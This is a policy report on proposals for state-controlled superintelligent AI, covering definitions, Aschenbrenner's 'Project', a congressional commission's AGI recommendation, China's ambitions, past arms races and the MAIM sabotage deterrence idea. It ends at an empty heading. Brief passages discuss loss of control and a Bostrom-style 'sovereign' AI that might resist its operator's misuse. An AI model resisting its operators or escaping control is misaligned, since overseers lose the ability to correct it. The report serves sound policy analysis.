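# Sovereign Superintelligence: Proposals for State-Controlled Superintelligent AI and How It Would Be Governed

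## What is meant by sovereign superintelligence?

Sovereign superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people in nearly every domain and that a state, or a group of states acting together, owns or directs. No government has shown that it has one, and the word "superintelligence" still usually refers to a "hypothetical form of intellect" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A number of people now propose that governments try to build such a system. Some want a single government to run a national project, others want several countries to share the work, and some opponents think nobody should build it.

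"Sovereign" has at least three meanings in this field, and "superintelligence" gained a second, much looser meaning in September 2026, when the United States government adopted it as a name for AI in general.

### Superintelligence and AGI

Most writers take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the word for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition excludes a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else, and a system that only matches a good professional. Bostrom left open how engineers might build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious.

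He also described three routes to the same level. A machine might think much as a person does but thousands of times faster. It might be qualitatively smarter than people, as people are smarter than other animals. Or a very large number of ordinary minds might work together so well that the group outperforms any existing institution. The last route is directly relevant to governments, because one that could run a million copies of a human-level system, all sharing what they learned, might in effect hold a superintelligence even though no single copy would qualify.

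Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work that humans can do, but definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a test that a system could pass while failing at things nobody pays for. Stricter definitions require expert performance in every intellectual field. Two officials who both want the state to step in "at AGI" could therefore have in mind dates that are years apart.

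### Compute, weights and the intelligence explosion

Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, often for months. Afterwards, the supply of chips limits how many copies of the model can run at once and how fast they work. Data centres need large buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so a government can find, subsidise or seize them, and hostile governments can find them too.

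Model weights are the billions or trillions of learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they fit in a file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it again. A spy could therefore steal the model by copying the weights, and a government that took over a company's data centres without getting the weights would have only the buildings and hardware.

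The intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again.

Whether that loop speeds up or dies away depends on how hard the next improvement is to find, which can be seen in a toy model. Suppose AI systems do all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and every doubling of total research effort to date brings *r* doublings in the useful work software gets out of each chip.

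- If *r* is 2, each doubling of software performance takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and progress runs away.
- If *r* is 1, the doublings arrive at a steady pace.
- If *r* is ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and there is no explosion.

Nobody knows the real value with confidence. The model also leaves out some constraints, such as the chips that experiments require, so a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for hardware. The question matters to governments because in the runaway case a lead of a few months could grow into one that rivals never close, while in the other cases it probably would not.

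### Three uses of "sovereign"

In politics, a sovereign is an authority that nobody can overrule. In this report, "sovereign superintelligence" means a superintelligent AI system over which a state has the final say.

"Sovereign AI" is a broader and more modest term for a country's control over the data, compute, models and norms of the AI it uses, at any level of capability. A health ministry wants sovereign AI if it wants an assistant that works in the national language, runs on domestic servers and obeys the country's own privacy law. The assistant need not be superhuman. Companies now sell much of this. Nvidia, the American designer of most of the leading AI chips, has promoted sovereign AI to governments for several years, and in 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers help with local data centres and localised versions of ChatGPT.

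A country that buys sovereign AI can gain something useful, particularly legal control over where its data are stored. But the vendor usually keeps the ability to design the next chip or train the next model, and the vendor's home government can restrict exports. The country can therefore buy a lot of sovereign AI and still depend on other countries for chips and models near the frontier.

Bostrom uses "sovereign" in yet another sense. In the same 2014 book, he sorted possible superintelligent systems by how they would behave. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A tool is software with no goals of its own. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range goals. The term describes how freely the AI acts, not who owns it, so a private company could build a sovereign, and a state-owned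 system could be an oracle instead.

These two senses can conflict. Bostrom observed that an oracle or a genie could give its operator enormous power and would offer little protection if the operator were foolish. A sovereign in his sense, once running, might resist misuse by its operator. But its builders would have to get its goals right the first time, because they could no longer count on confining it or on its waiting for instructions. A government that launched such a system would be deliberately giving up much of the control that made the project sovereign in the ordinary political sense. How much control it should give up, if any, is one of the harder design questions for a state project.

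The phrase "sovereign superintelligence" has no agreed definition and no founding text. In this report, it means superintelligence that a state or group of states owns or directs, so that no outside company or government can withdraw it or set its rules.

Under this definition, a ministry that rents a system over the internet does not have sovereign superintelligence, because the company can cut off its access. A government that downloads a model with published weights and runs it on its own machines cannot be cut off. But the developer's training has already fixed much of how the model behaves, and unless the government can retrain it, someone else has in practice set many of the rules. A government with clear legal authority to command a private laboratory on its territory does qualify, even if it owns no shares in the laboratory. A state whose superintelligence stopped obeying would still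 legally own the system but would no longer direct it, a situation that people in the field call loss of control.

### A ladder of state involvement

Governments can involve themselves in AI development to very different degrees, and proposals that sound alike often sit at different points on the scale. From the lightest involvement to the heaviest within one country, with the multinational case last, the rungs are:

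1. Under rules on private developers, companies build and own the systems while the state licenses, tests or fines them.
2. Through purchase and privileged access, the state buys AI services or gets to examine models before the public does.
3. With part ownership, the state holds shares, and perhaps board seats or a veto, in a company that still runs itself.
4. In a directed public-private consortium, firms keep their own staff and legal identity but pool chips and researchers under a government programme that sets the goals.
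5. After full nationalisation, the state owns the laboratories, the weights and the data centres and employs the researchers.
6. In a multinational body, several states own the project jointly and vote on its decisions, as European governments do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

The United States already has a policy on the second rung. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order requesting early access to advanced models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order requests a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

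Government regulation and early access to models fall short of sovereign superintelligence as defined above, because a private owner still decides what to build. Nationalisation, a multinational body, and a consortium that the government actually directs all meet the definition. Whether part ownership by the state meets it depends on the terms. A small non-voting stake gives the state a share of the profits and little else, while a single share with a veto over who may use the model could matter more than a majority holding.

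The ladder measures formal involvement, which can differ from actual control. Officials who nominally own a laboratory but cannot follow its research may direct it less than a regulator who understands a private firm well and can revoke its licence. The step from nationalisation to a multinational body differs in kind from the others because it brings in more states, each of which gives up some of its own control in return for a share of the whole.

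### The American renaming of September 2026

Recent American government documents often use the term "Super Intelligence", but this mostly reflects a choice of vocabulary rather than a programme to build the kind of machine Bostrom describes.

In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump called for the United States to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) immediately pointed out that he was borrowing an existing technical term. On 29 September, Trump made the change official with Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) and reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order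 ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. Existing regulations, contracts and grants can stay as they are.

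The executive order's legal definition of "Super Intelligence" contains no threshold of ability, although its opening section justifies the new name by the abilities of "today's frontier systems". The term means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a "machine-based system" that pursues objectives people have set and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That covers both a program that scores loan applications and the most capable model in the world. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* concludes that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies covered by federal law.

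The definition could change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities in the order's opening section, and to assess whether it should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the existing one. Only Congress could enact the new definition. In early December Giella was still using the borrowed definition to explain the term.

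Usage in the meantime is inconsistent. Giella found that the State Department describes Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" on a webpage that then uses "AI" four times. Of 12 Energy Department projects in an announcement about "Super Intelligence for science", half have "AI" in their names. The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one under which state agencies keep using "artificial intelligence", and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) described it as "declaring the obvious". Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, said that Congress would keep "SI" for models at or close to the high bar that the term originally set.

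Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and could be challenged under the First Amendment on free speech grounds.

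This confusion can lead people to misread policy documents. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a federal document that never mentions artificial intelligence may be using the new name for it. People can just as easily make the reverse mistake of applying the White House definition where it isn't intended. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as a line in the sand on "one type of AI". Under the White House definition, that ban would outlaw spam filters. A federal budget line for "sovereign Super Intelligence", if one appeared, might pay only for a chatbot on government servers.

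Spelling helps a little in telling the two meanings apart. People in the industry usually write "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump's version is two capitalised words. In this report, "superintelligence" always means Bostrom's kind, and the two-word form appears only as the American government's label.

### Capability in late 2026

AI systems now do a growing part of the work of improving AI, though most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic says its Claude models write much of the company's code. In October 2025 OpenAI set a target of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. But a company can hand most of its programming to an AI while people still choose the research questions and judge the answers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that superintelligence is coming soon and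 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Researchers disagree about whether these gains are the start of an intelligence explosion or faster engineering that will run into the limits of compute and human judgement.

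## Why do some argue that a state must build it?

People who want a state to build superintelligence usually argue from national security. Few of them set the argument out step by step, but most versions come down to this:

1. AI systems far more capable than people may arrive soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. The first state to have them may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival.
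3. Private companies cannot protect such a system from foreign spies, and they have no legitimate claim to hold that much power.
4. If one country holds back, a rival state will build the system anyway.
5. So the state must take charge of building it.

Someone could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion, because a government could guard and supervise private laboratories, or negotiate with its rival, instead of building superintelligence itself. The argument therefore also needs a reason to think these alternatives would fail, and its best-known advocate offers one.

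### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had only asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, so he has money at stake in the future he describes.

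His chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, is mainly a prediction. He thinks the United States will not let a start-up develop superintelligence once officials understand what it is, whatever anyone thinks of their reasons. His rough timeline runs as follows:

- In 2025 or 2026, startling jumps in capability arrive and AI brings the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year.
- Around 2026 or 2027, officials start asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. A frightening demonstration might prompt them, such as an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons, or they might discover Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories.
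- Between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site and the government backs a trillion-dollar computing cluster.
- In 2028 or 2029 the intelligence explosion gets under way, and by 2030 superintelligence exists.

Aschenbrenner thinks full nationalisation is possible but expects a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories, modelled on the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies and laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and the Senate would confirm the senior officials, because he does not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which the wartime government hid even from the vice president. On the previous section's ladder of state involvement, this is a directed public-private consortium.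 He points out that American companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never hold a finished one, so his version would leave private firms with an unusually large role.

Allies would join too, in an arrangement he compares to the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including some that are not democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves.

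Aschenbrenner thinks only a government can supply the vetting, monitoring and physical protection needed to keep the model weights from Chinese intelligence. He also thinks a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The armed forces could already seize power, but he says laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. He says the special governance structures of AI companies, by contrast, collapsed at their first test. He is presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

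He argues that regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, when the situation might change every week. Somebody would have to decide, for example, whether to delay a training run over ambiguous safety results while intelligence reports suggested that a rival had stolen the weights. He compares this to fighting a war. He also argues that competing companies would find it hard to slow down together, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety. He is not confident that the government would be competent, and he calls that perhaps the most important open question.

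### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and this was the first key recommendation in its 2024 annual report. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report chapter that supports the recommendation, lists two steps. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the defence secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top grade in a system that requires suppliers to fill priority orders before other orders.

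Both steps would help private companies build faster at public expense, but neither would make the government an owner. The recommendation leaves open who would own and command the result, and how anyone would keep it under control. Despite its name, the programme might not meet this report's definition of sovereign superintelligence.

The target is also unclear. The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that matching people and surpassing the best of them are different goals. USCC's *Recommendations*, on the Commission's website, uses "usurp" instead of "surpass".

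Two months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, sent the incoming president a memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, that instead recommended several "moonshots" in parallel. The think tank argued that AGI is not purely a contest of hardware and that the government could afford more than one moonshot. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington with a general in charge, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 vaccine programme. Supporters of a Manhattan Project therefore disagree about whether there should be one project or many, and how that choice would affect the distribution of power is a separate problem.

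### Washington's position in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 senior American officials were using much of this argument without concluding that the state must build superintelligence itself. In a September post reprinted in LBC's *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI*, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 30 September Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue". He rejected a pause on more advanced models, arguing that backing away while other countries developed the technology would not be a sound strategy for the United States. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that four days later Trump made him AI czar and chairman of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to review the risks and the existing laws.

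Clayton spoke one day after Trump's renaming order, so he may not have meant the kind of system Bostrom describes. His remark clearly expresses the fear of not being first, but it is weak evidence that the administration expects whoever builds a machine that outperforms everyone to gain a decisive advantage.

Clayton's remedy also differs from Aschenbrenner's. He compared AI with aviation, saying the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", and he thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can deal with many of the harms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the laboratories must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). In this position, companies build the AI and the state tries to keep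 the country ahead of China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that aim but told Fox News that the way to achieve it is not to "roll the dice on public safety", because a major accident could cause the country to lose its lead.

### How soon, and how decisive?

Nobody can settle the timing yet. Trent Kannegieter argued in Lawfare in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 depends on assumptions that need much more scrutiny (Kannegieter (2024)). OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher is close to Aschenbrenner's date for the start of an intelligence explosion, but it is only a target.

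Defenders of the national-security case can argue that even a moderate chance of superintelligence by 2030 could justify starting now on secure buildings, vetted staff and a chain of command, because these take years to put in place. That reasoning supports preparation, most of which would still be useful if the technology came late. It is a much weaker reason to rush to build superintelligence, since rushing would itself make the dangerous systems arrive sooner.

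I think the claim of a decisive advantage is harder to defend than the claim about timing alone, because it depends on several things going right in a row.

The leader would have to turn better software into weapons, defences or industry before the others caught up. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen, and predicts that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He argues that a lead of months would matter because of capabilities such as superhuman hacking and drone swarms that could strike a country's nuclear forces.

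A lead of months may not be decisive, though, if the intelligence explosion doesn't keep accelerating. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a related objection. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually as the technology improves. If that is also true of superintelligence, a state that built it second would be at a disadvantage but not defeated.

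In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence or just enjoy the economic growth, but Gwern doubted that the people who want a race had chosen any of these. Aschenbrenner would use the lead for safety research, building defences and enforcing a ban on rival projects. But enforcing a ban against a nuclear-armed state would be very difficult, and that state might act before the lead became decisive.

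### Why not leave it to the companies?

Those who doubt private companies worry about both theft and authority. Espionage is a real problem. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say that a foreign state was behind it (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*).

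State ownership does not guarantee secrecy, however. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and a hidden town, but Soviet spies still obtained enough information to help Moscow test a bomb in August 1949. A government could also give private laboratories much of what Aschenbrenner wants, including vetting and warnings from the intelligence agencies, without owning the laboratories. He would reply that the restrictions, including constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, would have to be so severe that the company would be private in name only.

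His argument about authority is stronger, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. This gives an elected government a better claim than a chief executive to command such a system, but it doesn't show that any government's existing checks would hold once it had one.

### Is China racing?

The rival in this argument is nearly always China. Its government wants to lead the world in AI, and some Chinese institutions openly want AGI. But there is little public evidence that the state has a programme to build AGI first.

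The Special Competitive Studies Project counted two "national programs with the open ambition to achieve AGI". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) does fundamental research and trains researchers. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) aims for safe and controllable AGI and draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience. The memo relies on the institutes' own websites and gives no budgets or chip counts, so it shows their stated aims but little about the scale of their work. In 2023 BIGAI's director, Song-Chun Zhu, urged the Chinese government to give AGI the priority it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the country's nuclear and space programme. That is the closest Chinese equivalent to the Commission's recommendation, though Zhu's request suggests that he did not think China already had such a programme.

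Official Chinese documents mostly describe something broader than superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 AI plan sets the goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $138 billion at the exchange rate the Commission used in 2024. Lovely reads this as a plan for ordinary industrial growth, and the goal he quotes doesn't mention a system that surpasses people. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, the kind that already powers chatbots. The "AI+" initiative of 2024 aims to put AI into the rest of the economy.

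Chinese companies are sometimes more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. But many leading Chinese developers publish their model weights, which is hard to square with a secret race for a decisive advantage, since every rival can download them. *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC working-group paper, attributes China's likely advantage to this openness combined with data from its factories, and warns that controls on training compute may not prevent that advantage. This is a serious competitive threat, but a Manhattan Project for AGI would not obviously address it.

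Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters in 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. The report does estimate that China has directed more than $150 billion in state-led investment to chips since 2014. Such spending would help an AGI programme, but China would also want chips for phones, cars and weapons, and it has wanted independence from foreign suppliers for decades.

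The physicist Steve Hsu, whom Gwern describes as a long-time China hawk, formed a similar impression in meetings with Chinese officials, investors and researchers in 2024. He found no Chinese Manhattan Project, and the people he met were quietly confident that China could copy whatever the Americans achieved and then produce it more cheaply. He gave this account before the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 drew far more political attention to AI, so it is dated. A visitor also could not rule out a secret programme, although one at the frontier would need data centres and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide.

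If China is a fast follower, the argument that a rival will build superintelligence anyway is weaker. China would still build it eventually, but by learning from whoever got there first, so an American sprint would bring that date forward. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that a follower with good spies might be only months behind, and that Beijing could decide to race faster than Washington could assemble a project from nothing. Both points are reasons to watch China closely and keep a project ready to start.

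### Two misjudged races

American scientists and officials have twice sped up the development of a dangerous technology to beat a rival who was not really racing. The main accounts are Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear analyst who took part in the second episode.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Leo Szilard helped write, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb had become possible and that Germany might be working on it. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months before. Roosevelt approved a full programme in October 1941. In June 1942, as the American effort was growing into the Manhattan Project, the German leadership decided against a crash programme, because its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years and the war needed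 the materials and labour elsewhere. The Allies learned this by late 1944, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he heard. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

The second case began with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957. A month later a committee of experts reported to President Eisenhower on what became known as the "missile gap", and by 1958 Air Force and CIA analysts estimated that the Soviets could have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American analysts took the threat seriously. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviets had hardly any. Ellsberg puts the number at four, all at one site, against about forty American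 missiles. The United States kept building missiles even after learning this.

Neither case proves that fear of a Chinese AGI programme is mistaken. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it needed four. Given what they knew in 1939, Einstein and Szilard were arguably right to raise the alarm. The more useful lesson is that the projects continued even after better information arrived. Anyone who proposes an AGI sprint because of a rival's programme should be able to say what evidence would show that the rival isn't sprinting, and who would then have the power to stop the project.

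### The Manhattan Project as a model

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the comparison with the atomic bomb is misleading American policymakers. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), she notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She says the analogy needs more examination on command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of racing.

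Gibbons's most developed point is about who decides, where she finds the nuclear analogy helpful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise release a powerful model on their own authority. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when many people use it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Nuclear policy has no real equivalent of releasing a general-purpose capability to the public.

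The nuclear chain of command, which Aschenbrenner holds up as proven, ends in one person, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that. This is a problem for his appeal to a "sane chain of command" for superintelligence. Moving control from a company's chief executive to a president would give the decision to someone with a democratic mandate, but it would still be one person's decision unless Congress wrote different rules for the project.

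Critics also object that today's programmes look nothing like the Manhattan Project. In 2025 a commentator in the South China Morning Post contrasted that project, where the government was the undisputed owner, with the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme that links the Energy Department with technology companies, and wrote that America had gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant".

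A defender of state control can drop much of the nuclear analogy and keep the argument. The national-security case rests on claims about espionage, military power and China, and would be no weaker if nobody had ever built an atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner himself prefers a defence contractor as the model for the project, and he notes that the wartime B-29 bomber, which Boeing built, cost more than the Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, concludes that such comparisons can inform policy even where the technologies differ substantially. The difference that Gibbons stresses can support state control as easily as undermine it. If one careless release could permanently give everyone a dangerous capability, a government has more reason to control the decision to release. It could do so with a power to block releases,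 without owning the laboratory.

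## How would rival states respond to such a project?

A government that builds superintelligence to make itself safer makes other governments less safe, and they are likely to respond. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Each side's precautions look like preparations for an attack, so the other side takes its own, and both end up in more danger even if neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage over defenders and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

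A national superintelligence project could meet both conditions. The same system might design vaccines or plan the destruction of a rival's nuclear forces, and a foreign analyst looking at photographs of the data centre cannot tell which use its owner intends. The usual argument for the project makes this worse. If American officials tell Congress that the first country to have superintelligence will dominate the rest, Chinese officials will hear them and have to plan for the possibility that the Americans are right.

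### Race, steal, sabotage or bargain

A government that expects a rival to dominate it has four main responses, which it can combine.

The obvious response is to race. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how this might happen. In the model, a country's AI power grows through investment in chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, until one of these runs short. Once leaders start comparing their country with an adversary, each side's growth pushes the other to invest more. The model maps causes and effects without estimating their strength, so it cannot show how fast a race would go.

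A rival state can also steal the model's weights, which would suit a country that aims to copy the leader quickly, as China may. A state that is confident it can get a copy has less reason to attack the project. But fear of theft pushes the leading state to hide its project, which makes other states more afraid of it.

Sabotage follows from the same model, because each side gains by worsening the other's shortages. Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's use of drones to target data centres as a direct attack of this kind. This shows that a government will treat data centres as targets, but it is much weaker evidence that a government would attack one in peacetime, in a nuclear-armed country, to stop a training run.

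Bargaining could mean mutual restraint, or a share of the benefits for countries that stay out of the race, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner would offer. The political scientist James Fearon described the difficulty with such bargains in 1995. A country that will be far stronger next year can promise not to use its strength, but nobody will be able to enforce the promise by then, so the weaker country may prefer to act now. Faster AI progress makes this problem worse.

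### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think threats could achieve what promises cannot. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument for this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta.

Their strategy has three parts:

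- Deterrence would stop the great powers from bidding for dominance.
- Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips and protect model weights, and companies would build safeguards against misuse into their services.
- Competitiveness covers what a country can do to stay strong within those limits, such as making AI chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan, building drones and making it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate.

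Rival states could cooperate on nonproliferation, since none of them wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Their response to a national superintelligence project would fall under deterrence.

If the United States began the Manhattan Project for AGI that a congressional commission recommended, China would arguably have a reason to stop it whichever outcome it expected. If American researchers lost control of the system, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If they kept control, China would face a country that could do whatever it liked.

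Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival state would also have the means to sabotage the project. They argue that satellites would easily spot a giant computing site in the desert and that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal insiders.

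Each superpower should therefore assume that its rivals will disable any bid for dominance before it succeeds. The three authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. They think the United States and China are already in this position because both have the means of sabotage. In their view, MAIM needs no treaty, only governments that recognise their situation.

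They describe a ladder of possible attacks. It starts with spying on AI developers, followed by secret sabotage of a project, for which their precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

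To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and to build the largest data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying, so that governments could leave alone the data centres that only run consumer services. They hope the standoff would not last for decades but give way to a slow, internationally supervised attempt at superintelligence, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits.

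The proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether they meant a prediction or a recommendation. They make both, since they call MAIM "the default" but also suggest that states improve their ability to disable AI projects with cyberattacks. A reader could accept the prediction and still think that following the recommendation would make a conflict more likely.

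### Seeing a rival's progress

A government cannot stop a project in time unless it knows how far the project has progressed. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that judging this progress is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a chatbot or a system that automates AI research. A better algorithm could also put a rival ahead without any new construction.

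Even the size of the leading state's advantage is uncertain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Trump said the American lead over China was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", then added that some people thought it was two years. A government deciding whether to attack would need a much better estimate than this offhand remark.

Rival states would have the least time to respond in an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which automated research compresses ten years of progress into one. At that pace, an intelligence report that reached a president three months late would be out of date by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress.

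Spies can learn things that satellites cannot show, and Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies would be easy to spy on. That may be true today, but the project Aschenbrenner wants, with vetted researchers in a guarded compound, would be harder to spy on. This kind of project is also the most likely to alarm a rival, and the security that keeps thieves out would make it harder for the rival to check that nothing threatening is going on inside.

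### Red lines and credible threats

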